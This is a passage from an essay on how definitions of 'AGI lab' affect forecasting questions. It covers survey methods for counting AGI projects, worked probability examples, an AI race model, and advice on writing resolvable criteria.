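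Both surveys came out before ChatGPT, so neither total is a good guide to how many AGI builders exist now. But the surveys are far more thorough than Schuett and colleagues' list of five companies or Aguirre's list of eight. In its appendices, the 2020 survey describes each project it counted and gives a reason for each notable one it left out, so readers can see which decisions produced the total.

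### How the 2020 team chose projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues did most of their searching between June and September 2020. They started from the 2017 list and eleven earlier surveys of AGI research, then went through three years of the field's main journal and conference proceedings. They ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and took suggestions from readers of the first survey. They used only public information and searched only in English, so they treat their count of 72 projects as a minimum.

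A project qualified if it identified as AGI, or if it did research to build something "considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence". The first part is the self-description test. The second part mixes stated aims with actual work and doesn't specify who has to consider the thing AGI, though in practice the survey researchers decided.

The surveys also set a fairly low bar for AGI, defining it as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains and adding that AI "can be general without being highly sophisticated". This is closer to general-purpose AI than to a machine that can do roughly everything people can. A project could therefore qualify with a more modest goal than most people now associate with an AGI lab.

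The team counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown a visible sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a new paper or a change to its website. This didn't have to show progress on AGI, because a project might keep its research private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted, so 72 is the number of projects active at some point in those three years, and the number active on any one day was probably lower.

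### The exception for deep learning

Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded any project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI.

The reason for not including every deep-learning project was mostly practical. There were far too many to examine one at a time, and including them all would have swamped the results and led to the "unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work". Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning could ever be extended to AGI or whether AGI needed different kinds of algorithms.

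The exception made the survey manageable, but it set a stricter standard for deep learning, the method that later produced the most capable AI systems. A deep-learning lab had to pass the self-description test, while a group building a cognitive architecture, a computer model of how the parts of a mind work together, could qualify on its research alone. CLARION, a project at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is on the list even though its stated aim is to "investigate the fundamental structures of the human mind".

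Read literally, the 2020 rule would have excluded Anthropic, founded in 2021, because its first big funding announcement never mentioned AGI.

The team may not have applied the rule that literally, though. Tencent AI Lab is among the 72, even though its website didn't mention AGI as a research interest. Its entry refers to a Tencent program that beat top players at a video game in 2019. The company reported that this program would eventually help it towards AGI. A strict resolver would probably have rejected that evidence as too weak.

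Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most of deep learning, but acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look substantially different from how they had described it.

### From 45 projects to 72

Most of the increase from 45 projects in the 2017 survey to 72 in the 2020 survey came from searching more thoroughly. In 2020 the team also worked out which of the projects it had found were already active in 2017, which raised the total for that year from 45 to 70.

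| Projects | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the 2017 survey | 45 | 33 |
| New to the 2020 survey, active in both years | 24 | 24 |
| New to the 2020 survey, active only in 2017 | 1 | 0 |
| Became active after 2017 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 72 |

The 2020 survey revised the 2017 total from 45 projects to 70, a much larger change than the increase from 70 to 72 over the next three years. In that time 13 projects stopped and 15 started, while 57 were active in both years.

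Much of the difference came from the new sources the team used. It found 14 projects through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. Without those 26, its total for 2020 would have been 46, one more than Baum found in 2017.

Six of the 25 projects added for 2017 had no public website until later, so a better search in 2017 could have found at most 19 of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that about six more projects were operating out of public view in 2020. A fairer comparison might therefore cover only projects that were visible at the time, which gives 64 for 2017 and 72 for 2020. On that basis the field grew by eight projects, more than two but far fewer than 27.

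The total for 2017 rose by more than half because of how the team searched, rather than how it defined a project. The team describes the changes to its classification methods as minor. Two forecasters who agree completely on what an AGI project is could still get very different counts if only one of them searched GitHub.

Most of the projects that the first survey missed were tiny. Of the 39 that were new in 2020, 25 were in the smallest size category (roughly five full-time staff or fewer), and none was in the two largest. On the full list, 53 of the 72 projects are in the two smallest categories. Only four are in the largest: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Each of these counts the same towards the total as Drayker, a Brazilian project with apparently one member, whose published plan was to finish its first main projects between 2027 and 2030. A threshold for computing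 power would remove nearly all the small projects, which make up most of the count.

### Claims without visible work

Fitzgerald and colleagues left another 39 projects out of the 72 and listed them in a separate appendix. These projects associated themselves with AGI, often only in an online profile, but showed little or no work on it. One was a checkers program tagged AGI on GitHub. MetaQuants, an investment platform, and PeakPerformance, a computing company, advertised AGI on Crunchbase, but neither had a working website.

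The team suggests that some of these projects used the term to attract attention, for example by appearing in more search results. If so, "AGI" was already useful for publicity in 2020, well before investors put billions into companies that used the term. The team also concedes that some of the 39 may have been doing real AGI research that outsiders couldn't see.

A self-description test loose enough to accept a tag or a profile would add all 39, for a total of up to 111. But 31 of them are GitHub pages, many for one person's coursework or hobby, so the team's description of most of the 39 as small corporate projects doesn't fit its own list very well. Code isn't an organisation, so a question about AGI startups would have no reason to count it. The other eight look more like companies, with a business website or a Crunchbase profile, and adding only those would give a total of up to 80.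 Both totals are upper limits, because some of the 72 never claimed to be building AGI and would drop out under a pure self-description test.

These differences come from the definition, unlike the increase from 45 to 70. The researchers already had all the evidence, and the total depends on how much weight they give to a claim without supporting evidence.

It wasn't always obvious which projects had only a claim. Nigel, a product of the Oregon company Kimera, is among the 72. Kimera called it "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology", while a news report described it as an assistant similar to Apple's Siri. Lisa, an assistant from AI Machine, is among the 39, although its makers also presented it as true AGI. The team presumably found more activity behind Nigel, which was also on the 2017 list, but the two entries don't look very different. Astrum, a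 Canadian startup, is also among the 72, even though it may have had no full-time staff left after its founder took a job elsewhere.

### Borderline projects and the reasons given

A third appendix covers 69 notable projects that the team considered and rejected. Forty were no longer active, 29 weren't AGI and 15 weren't doing research and development of the right kind. The counts add up to more than 69 because some projects were rejected for more than one reason.

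The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI are in this appendix because they worked on making AGI safe rather than building it. The Atlas Fellow market probably excludes Redwood and ARC for much the same reason.

The team also looked carefully for AGI projects at seven big companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the team saw no sign that the company's AI group was doing so, and therefore didn't count his ambition as a company project. LeCun's agenda raises the same problem for Meta. Excluding Alibaba was reasonable in 2020 but would be hard to defend now that the company's chief executive has called AGI only a starting point.

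Other decisions about which projects to include were less clear-cut. Two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were neuroscience projects that began under Henry Markram in Lausanne. Blue Brain's stated goal was to simulate a mouse brain. The Human Brain Project, to which the European Commission had committed $1 billion over ten years, had goals that included studying diseases and reducing animal experiments. The team counts both because it treats a computer simulation of a brain as a type of AGI, though its entries quote neither project as saying that it wanted to build AGI.

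That view is defensible for a simulated human brain but harder to defend for a simulated mouse brain, unless a wide range of domains means only the ones mice deal with, or the mouse brain is a step towards a human one. The team considered the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme, because it resembled Blue Brain, but rejected it for focusing on basic neuroscience. The distinction seems to be that Blue Brain was building a simulation, while the BRAIN Initiative was developing tools to show how brain cells and circuits interact.

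The survey team listed Microsoft Research AI but not Google Brain, although their entries are quite similar. Microsoft's group said it wanted to use what it learned about intelligence to "develop a more general, flexible artificial intelligence", and the survey team counted it while noting that much of its work wasn't specifically about AGI. Google Brain had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI research, but its entry states no such aim, and the team rejected it as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI" because it mainly worked on machine learning. The Atlas Fellow market's author later reached the same verdict on Google Brain, after Google had published its plans for Pathways.

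CommAI, a project at Facebook's AI research lab, qualified as an AGI project because it aimed to develop "general-purpose artificial agents" that would help people in their daily lives. In the Manifold argument over Google Brain, an intention to develop general-purpose AI was not enough. The decisions differ partly because Fitzgerald and colleagues had defined AGI by its breadth, without requiring human-level ability.

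Uber AI Labs seems to have qualified mainly because of its origins. Uber created it in 2016 by buying Geometric Intelligence, a startup based on the psychologist Gary Marcus's ideas about AGI, especially how a system could learn from less data. The lab's entry in the survey includes no statement from Uber that it was pursuing AGI. According to the entry, Uber had recently closed the lab, but it still counted as active because it had been running within the three-year window.

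### Teams, subsidiaries and parent companies

Fitzgerald and colleagues give no explicit rule for what counts as one project, but in their entries they generally treat the team or subsidiary doing the work as the project and name the parent organisation separately. For example, they list Google as the lead institution for DeepMind and Facebook as the lead institution for CommAI. They assessed three groups at Google separately, accepting DeepMind and rejecting Google Brain and the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab.

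This lets a researcher include the part of a big company that works on AGI and leave out the rest. The team judged size in the same way. Microsoft Research AI had more than 100 researchers, but the team put it in a category for projects with about 30 to 50 full-time staff, apparently because so much of its work was not on AGI.

However, one institution can then count more than once. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Temple University each have two projects on the list. One of Temple's is a research assistant's variation on the project of the professor he worked for. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project also share a lead institution. Counting each lead institution once would reduce the total from 72 to 69. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the 2006 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, led two projects with different lead institutions, so they would still count separately.

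Takeovers also affect the count. Maluuba, a Montréal company that said it wanted to "solve artificial general intelligence", was on the 2017 list. Microsoft bought it that year and later absorbed it into its Montréal research team. The 2020 survey therefore lists Maluuba as inactive, although some of its people may have continued the same research. If the surveys had counted parent companies instead of projects, Maluuba would have stopped being a separate entry in 2017.

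For questions about companies, the type of institution matters more than any of this. Only 45 of the 72 projects were at least partly in companies, and 39 of those companies were private. A question about "AGI startups" would therefore start with at most 39 candidates, and criteria for age or funding could reduce that number.

The team was stricter about parent organisations when it recorded each project's goals for AGI. It accepted only explicit statements by the project or its members and ignored anything the parent had said. This prevented a company's general promises from being counted as its AI team's goals, but it also meant that only three of the 45 corporate projects were recorded as seeking profit. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the real number may be higher, since other companies were plainly trying to sell AGI products without calling profit a goal. A resolver who accepts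 only explicit statements about building AGI could undercount in the same way.

The surveys acknowledge how much they depend on judgement. They endorse Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set", meaning that it has no sharp boundary, and warn that "Different researchers may interpret the same data in different ways". They present their results as one take on the field and invite readers to check the evidence. They report no test in which different people classified the same projects independently, which would have shown how often the surveys' rules led to the same answer.

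Some inconsistencies remained even though a single team applied written rules. The introduction to the main appendix gives the number of active projects in 2020 as 70, but the appendix contains 72. The artificial-life simulator project-origin appears in two appendices, once as a notable but inactive project and once among the 39 projects that claimed a focus on AGI.

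## How the definition changes the forecast

Two forecasters who agree about every AI company can still give different forecasts about "AGI labs" if one means Schuett and colleagues' five companies and the other means the 72 projects in the 2020 survey. How much their forecasts differ depends on the kind of question.

| Question | Effect of a wider definition |
|---|---|
| How many AGI builders are there? | The number rises |
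| Will any AGI builder do X? | The chance of YES rises or stays the same |
| Will all AGI builders do X? | The chance of YES falls or stays the same |
| Which AGI builder will be first? | The added organisations take probability from the others |
| Will this person found an AGI builder? | The chance of YES rises or stays the same |

The number of AGI builders depends mostly on the definition used to count them. The definition also matters when forecasting how many will succeed, as in *How many companies and governments will create AGI by 2032?*, a market with only five traders. When someone asked which definition of AGI applied, the creator replied, "No particular definition in mind". The wording also leaves out universities, and two companies that built AGI together could count as one or two. The prices can't resolve these ambiguities, since the options add up to 292%.

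Some questions fix the set of labs in advance. One on Metaculus is about how many of "the top 2026 AI labs" will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034. A lab founded in 2028 can't be counted, however important it becomes. Once someone has decided which labs were at the top in 2026, forecasters only have to predict what those labs will do.

A wider definition can make a majority more or less likely. Suppose four of five AGI labs (80%) publish a safety policy. If a wider definition adds 67 organisations and three of them publish one, the share falls to 7 of 72, or about 10%. If all 67 publish one, it rises to 71 of 72, or about 99%.

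The boundary can also decide a comparison between two groups. In *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies in AI technology?*, the creator counts DeepMind's work as that of an AI-specific company and the rest of Google's work as Big Tech's. Now that Google Brain is part of DeepMind, Google's best models would count against Big Tech. The creator may cancel the market if that distinction has blurred and would decide the result.

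For a question about one founder, a looser definition means that more of the companies the founder could start would count. The effect is easier to see in a group, as in the Atlas Fellow market. If each of 230 people had an independent 0.1% chance of founding an AGI builder under a strict definition, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 21%. If a looser definition raised each person's chance to 0.4%, it would be about 60%. These inputs are invented, as are those in the worked examples below unless a source is named.

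### Any and all

The forecast for "Will thieves steal a model from any AGI lab next year?" depends on how many labs the definition includes. If each of n labs has a chance p of losing a model, and the thefts are independent, the chance that no lab loses one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, that gives about 10% for five labs and 77% for 72.

The jump to 77% depends on assuming that a one-person project is as tempting a target as OpenAI. If the other 67 organisations have only a 0.2% chance each, the combined probability is 1 − 0.98^5 × 0.998^67, or about 21%. That is still about twice the figure for the five big labs alone, so a forecaster can't ignore small organisations just because each is unlikely to matter.

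The organisations' chances are probably very unequal when the event requires a lot of money or computing power. FutureSearch forecasts that Thinking Machines, the best equipped of its six newer companies, will have 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards about ten gigawatts. FutureSearch's median date for a first frontier model from any of the six is April 2031, for Safe Superintelligence, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. Including these companies in the definition would hardly change a forecast of who will train the largest model next year.

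But some things are easier for a small company. On the Metaculus question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause by 2025?* (AABoyles, 2020), forecasters ended up giving a 1% chance that a major company would promise to share extraordinary profits from AI, and the question resolved No. A startup with no profits would give up almost nothing by making that promise, and might welcome the publicity. Without the word "major", the right forecast could have been much higher. Including small companies could likewise raise the forecast for a claim to have built AGI, since any company can make that claim in a press release.

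Counting more labs lowers the probability that a question about "all" labs resolves yes. If each lab has a 90% chance of publishing a safety policy by some date, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is 59% for five labs (0.9^5) and 19% for 16 labs (0.9^16).

A single doubtful member can lower the forecast even further. Adding a hobby project with a 5% chance of publishing anything to the five labs reduces the forecast from 59% to 3%. For an "all" question, it may be worth spending more time on whether the definition includes the organisation least likely to publish than on the plans of the best-known labs.

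### Organisations that move together

These calculations assume that organisations behave independently, which is seldom true of AI companies. They buy the same chips, use similar methods, hire each other's staff and react to each other. In the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

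Suppose the only realistic way to steal a model is through a flaw in software that every lab uses. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding one next year, and if they do, each lab independently has a 20% chance of losing a model. Each lab's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one theft is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^5), or 6.7%, for five labs, and just under 10% for 72. The wider definition adds about three points, instead of the 67 it would add if the labs' overall risks were independent, because adding labs doesn't make attackers more likely to find the flaw.

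Correlation also makes forecasts for "all" questions less sensitive to the definition. Say there is an 80% chance of a law that makes every lab publish a safety policy, and without the law each lab has a 50% chance of publishing one. Each lab's chance is again 90%. The chance that all of them publish is about 81% for five labs and 80% for 16, so including more labs barely changes the forecast.

Whether or not organisations' outcomes are correlated, adding one can never make it less likely that at least one does something, or more likely that all of them do. Correlation also doesn't change the expected number that do it, which is the sum of their individual chances. In the theft example, the expected number is 0.1 thefts for five labs at 2% each and 1.44 for 72. If the answer is an average, a question about how many labs will have a model stolen therefore still depends on the definition, even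 when all the labs use the same software and the thefts would come many at once in rare years.

### Who will be first

A well-designed question about who will build AGI first includes an option for any developer it doesn't list. Metaculus opened *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) on 7 August 2025, and it can stay open until the end of 2075. In a copy from 7 June 2026, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% and "Other" 10.5%. Two other options shared the remaining 8.4%.

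"Other" has to cover every organisation outside the five named options, including those not yet founded. A forecaster who picks Alphabet therefore doesn't need to know whether Aramco or Flapping Airplanes counts as an AGI builder, because the pick would be wrong if either of them built AGI first.

Without that option, the definition would matter again. If only the five named options could win and forecasters kept their relative chances, Alphabet's share would rise from 33.1% to 37% (33.1 / 89.5) and Anthropic's from 26.4% to 29.5%. Each share would then be the option's chance of being first if one of the five were first, rather than its overall chance.

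The 10.5% also suggests that forecasters expect little from a typical small project. Split equally among 67 organisations, it gives each about 0.16%, roughly a two-hundredth of Alphabet's chance. The split is probably unequal, since a few well-funded startups and perhaps a government project must account for much of the total.

Catch-all options are sometimes correct. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize artificial general intelligence competition?*, forecasters chose among six well-known companies and "Another organization". The final forecast was 29% for OpenAI and 28% for "Another organization", which was the correct answer. Winning a competition is much easier than building AGI, so this is only weak evidence that an unnamed organisation will build AGI.

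Other questions split up the catch-all option. One Manifold market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, has separate options for another company (10% at one point), a government or group of governments (9%), and a university, independent researcher or nonprofit (0.7%). It also combines OpenAI and Microsoft in one option, which made sense when Microsoft was pursuing AGI through OpenAI. Now that Microsoft may pursue AGI alone, that option would win if either company got there first.

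Other questions sort by type of institution. In MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, Metaculus forecasters around October 2024 gave a 4% chance that the group would belong to a university. The companion questions stood at 89% for a for-profit corporation, 10% for a government project and 10% for a nonprofit. These add up to 113%, which may be consistent because the categories can overlap. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, so if OpenAI had built AGI, a resolver could have answered yes to both the for-profit and nonprofit questions.

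### Claims to have built AGI

Existing forecasting questions about claims of AGI differ in who can make the claim and what they have to say. On 20 December 2024, RyanBeck (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* "Major" has no standard meaning. A Manifold market about secret AGI, *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025 that a major AI lab*, explains "major AI lab" as "OpenAI, Deepmind, Anthropic, etc", so the resolver has to decide whether xAI or Meta counts.

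An early Metaculus forecast from 355 people was 5%, with a range from 2% to 10%. By late November 2025, the forecast was 1%, from 371 people. A version of the question in Metaculus's AI forecasting tournament that autumn resolved No.

Many more companies could qualify in *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a prediction market displayed by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare. The company can be public or private, and doesn't have to be an AI developer. Its existence and identity must be verifiable, and at least two of the listed news organisations must have covered its finances or profile, which rules out a startup with no press coverage.

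The rules require the company to officially announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. A similar market, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, covers only OpenAI but has simpler rules. OpenAI has to announce that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for checking this.

| Who can make the claim | Deadline | Forecast | Date of forecast |
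|---|---|---|---|
| A major AI lab (Metaculus) | End of 2025 | 1% | Late November 2025 |
| OpenAI (Solflare) | End of 2026 | 15% | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI (Solflare) | End of 2027 | 26% | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI (Solflare) | End of 2029 | 44% | 3 April 2026 |
| Any verifiable company (Solflare) | End of 2028 | 64% | 8 June 2026 |
| Any verifiable company (Solflare) | End of 2029 | 71% | 8 June 2026 |
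| Any verifiable company (Solflare) | End of 2030 | 73% | 8 June 2026 |

The difference between 1% and 64% is partly due to the time each forecast covered. The Metaculus forecasters had about a month left, while Solflare's traders had more than two and a half years. Converting the 64% to a constant yearly chance gives about 33%, still far above the early Metaculus forecast of 5% for a full year. But AI had improved a great deal between those two forecasts, which may explain part of the remaining gap, whichever organisations were allowed to make the claim.

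The two Solflare markets are easier to compare because both have prices for the end of 2029. If they differed only in who could make the claim, other companies would account for the whole gap between 44% and 71%. In the 56% of cases where OpenAI made no announcement, another company would make one about 48% of the time (27 / 56). However, the prices are two months apart, and the market for any company has stricter rules on wording. An announcement that OpenAI had attained "AGI-level" ability might satisfy a lenient resolver in the OpenAI market but fail in the other. The stricter wording should lower the price for any company, so including more companies could add more than 27 points. News in April and May could also have widened or narrowed the gap.

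The prices for OpenAI alone are consistent with earlier ones. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

A question can also depend on a government's declaration rather than a company's. For RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved within that country by 31 July 2026?*, a company's or university's own claim to have AGI was not enough, but a formal announcement by an American official that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have been enough. Such a question doesn't need a list of AGI builders, because the government chooses which one to name.

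### Testing the rules on OpenAI and a small firm

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "I think we're there", and left readers to judge for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI is a verifiable company and a major lab by any definition, so the only doubt is whether his statement qualifies. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

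Brockman's statement probably counts under a rule that requires only a claim, but probably not under one that requires an official announcement, since he had the chance to make it formal and avoided doing so. Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived does not count under Solflare's rule, which requires a company to claim the achievement for itself.

Integral AI is the opposite case, a small company that made a prominent claim. Two former Google researchers founded the Tokyo company in 2021. In a December 2025 press release, it announced that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". Its three conditions for AGI were that the system teach itself new skills without existing data or human help, learn them without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. The company reported that robots had learned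 new skills in real environments without supervision.

In the same press release, Integral AI says it "builds embodied artificial general intelligence", so it passes the self-description test more easily than Anthropic does. If the Metaculus question had covered any organisation that said it was building AGI, a lenient resolver could have counted the press release as a claim and resolved the question YES in December 2025. But hardly anyone would call Integral AI a major lab, so the word "major" was enough to exclude it.

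Under Solflare's rules, the wording of the announcement matters more than the size of the company. A resolver would have good reason to reject "AGI-capable", because it is very similar to the phrases that the rules reject by name, though not one of them, and the chief executive, Jad Tarifi, described the model as "still in its infancy". The announcement would also have to come after the market opened. If the company now announced that it had "developed AGI", and two of the listed news organisations had profiled it, the market would have to resolve YES, even if nobody else believed the claim.

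A price of 73% for an announcement of AGI by any company includes the chance that some company with enough press coverage makes the claim first, so it is not a 73% chance of AGI. If 100 such companies each had an independent 1% chance of making the claim before the deadline, the chance of at least one claim would be 63%, even if none of the leading labs announced anything.

### Forecasting before the meaning is clear

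Often a forecaster has to give a number without knowing how the resolver will read the question. The sensible method is to forecast the outcome under each reading and then average, giving more weight to the likelier readings:

P(YES) = sum over all readings of P(reading) × P(YES given that reading)

Suppose the question is whether an AGI lab will release a free model that passes a difficult test next year. There is a 70% chance that the resolver counts every developer of large general-purpose models, in which case YES is 95% likely. There is a 30% chance that the resolver counts only companies that say they are building AGI, in which case YES is 30% likely. The forecast is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 75.5%.

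That figure is correct as a forecast of the ruling, but it is a poor forecast under either reading. Someone who wants to know what self-declared AGI labs will do should use 30%, because the market price would badly mislead them. Every ten points of probability moved from the lenient reading to the strict one lower the forecast by 6.5 points, so a single comment from the market's creator could move the price more than months of AI news.

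The calculation changes slightly if the resolver might cancel the question. On Manifold, cancelling returns traders' mana, so only the cases with a ruling matter for the price. If the lenient reading has a 60% chance, the strict one 25% and cancellation 15%, the chance of a YES ruling is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 64.5%. Dividing by the 85% chance of a ruling gives a forecast of 75.9%. A forecaster who reported 64.5% would be treating every cancellation as a NO.

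The hard part is estimating how likely each reading of "AGI lab" is to be used to resolve the question. Forecasters can easily give too much weight to the reading they find most sensible. The question creator's examples and earlier rulings are better evidence than a forecaster's own idea of what the term ought to mean.

### Counting competitors in a race

A miscount can also distort models of AI risk. GCRI became interested in the number of projects because of a race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

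A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at e = 1 it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When no team can do better by changing its choice alone, they all choose a safety level of s = μ / (n × e), capped at 1. Each team is therefore less careful when there are more teams. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters to the team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals.

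With μ = 2 and e = 0.5, for example, the formula becomes s = 4 / n.

| Number of teams | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 (Schuett and colleagues' list) | 0.8 | 20% |
| 8 (Aguirre's list) | 0.5 | 50% |
| 72 (the 2020 survey) | 0.06 | 94% |

Going from Schuett and colleagues' list to Aguirre's more than doubles the chance of disaster in the model, although nothing in the world has changed. But putting 72 into the formula would be a mistake, because the model draws every team's capability from the same range, which makes each team equally likely to be the strongest. Drayker, which appears to have one member, is not as likely as DeepMind to be the strongest. The formula should use something closer to the number of organisations with a serious chance of finishing first.

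In the version of the model where all teams know each other's capabilities, the total number of teams matters much less. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Adding 67 hobby projects changes nothing, because none is close enough to threaten the leader. But if the count omits a strong competitor that cuts the lead to 0.15, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

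For this purpose, overlooking one serious rival is worse than including dozens of hopeless ones. A count could overlook Safe Superintelligence, for example. According to FutureSearch, it has raised about $8 billion and has around 50 staff, but deliberately releases no products, so a resolver who looked only at published models wouldn't find it.

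## Writing criteria that can be resolved

Question writers can prevent many of these problems before anyone makes a forecast. No wording covers everything that might happen to an organisation over several years, but some mistakes are common.

### How questions fail

A question can fail because one of its words has several reasonable meanings. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*, the rules didn't define "suit", and traders disagreed about whether any formal-looking outfit counted. "AGI lab" has far more possible meanings than "suit", so leaving it undefined would probably cause more disagreement.

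Even clearly worded criteria can leave a case uncovered. Suppose a question resolves YES if a study finds that software transcribes speech more accurately than people. If the study finds that the software is better at business meetings but worse at most other speech, the resolver has no instructions for that result. A question about the number of AGI builders has a similar gap if its criteria don't cover a merger between two of them.

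A question can also resolve exactly as written without answering what its author wanted to know. Someone might ask whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the United States took over General Motors to protect car production, a resolver who read the question literally could answer YES because the company has done research on self-driving cars.

Juan Gil calls such questions "misaligned" in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* and gives a real example. Traders on Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile, and it did. But the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to confirm the launch, so the question resolved NO. Gil thinks this hurt the traders more than anyone who relied on their forecasts, because the traders had apparently been forecasting the launch itself.

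### Automated questions and missing sources

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often carefully written questions still fail. A team at FutureSearch collected 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had AI agents search the web and draft 14,073 questions from them. Other agents checked each draft and kept it only if it got top marks for quality, clarity and how easily an agent could resolve it. After removing duplicates, the team had 1,499 questions, about one draft in nine, due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

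In January 2026, three AI agents looked up the answer to each question, and a different model also researched the 131 they disagreed on. An expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The agents got four of these wrong. They gave the wrong yes-or-no answer to two, and answered two others that should have had no answer.

The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulling. From this, the team estimates that about 3.9% of all its questions needed annulling, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, which is still within the interval. Many Metaculus questions also run for years, which gives problems more time to arise.

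All three questions failed because the sources their criteria relied on didn't have the data, not because of ambiguous wording. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and the sources for the other two didn't publish what was needed. In a separate check, however, expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

These results are encouraging for question writers willing to discard eight of every nine drafts, but they may not carry over to questions about AGI builders. Most of the questions covered subjects like court cases, hurricanes and economic statistics, where an official body often publishes the answer. Staying faithful to the original idea is the hard part of writing questions about an "AGI lab", but the team told its drafting agents to put a clear resolution ahead of faithfulness and didn't report how far the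 questions had drifted.

The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. If a search finds no reports of a war, there was probably no war, but an obscure event may happen without being reported. To resolve the Atlas Fellow market NO, someone would have to check about 230 people, any of whom might have founded a tiny company. At the expert's average of 13 minutes per question, checking every fellow would take about 50 hours.

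### Five ways to decide who counts

The simplest criterion is a list of named organisations, such as "OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI". Any resolver can apply it, and forecasters don't have to guess whether the author would count Aramco. A fixed list suits a question that ends within a year or two, but it can't be used for a question about startups that don't exist yet.

Question writers often add a general rule to their list of organisations to cover newcomers, but the rule can conflict with the list. A Manifold question about whether AGI will come from a company whose primary product involves selling a model through an API (which lets other software use the model) gives Google and OpenAI as examples. Traders pointed out that Google's main product is search and OpenAI's is ChatGPT. The author had also named X as a company that didn't qualify as of August 2024. X later began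 selling access to its model, and one trader argued that if Google counts, X must too. The author could have avoided these disputes by stating whether the examples or the rule took priority.

A writer can instead require a dated quotation from an official source, such as a company's website or a filing. The resolver saves a copy so that anyone who doubts the ruling can read the quotation. This method is the natural choice for a self-description test, but it is the easiest to manipulate, and it works only if someone chooses to make a statement, which the Department of Defense chose not to do.

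A measurable threshold avoids many arguments about what words mean. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is based on a prediction that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location for a US government project. The question changes "a few hundred" to "at least 200", which is much clearer, though a project with 199 researchers would not count and the resolver still has to decide who belongs to the core team. A threshold also needs a reliable source for the figure, and a government might keep the number secret, just as AI companies often keep their training compute secret.

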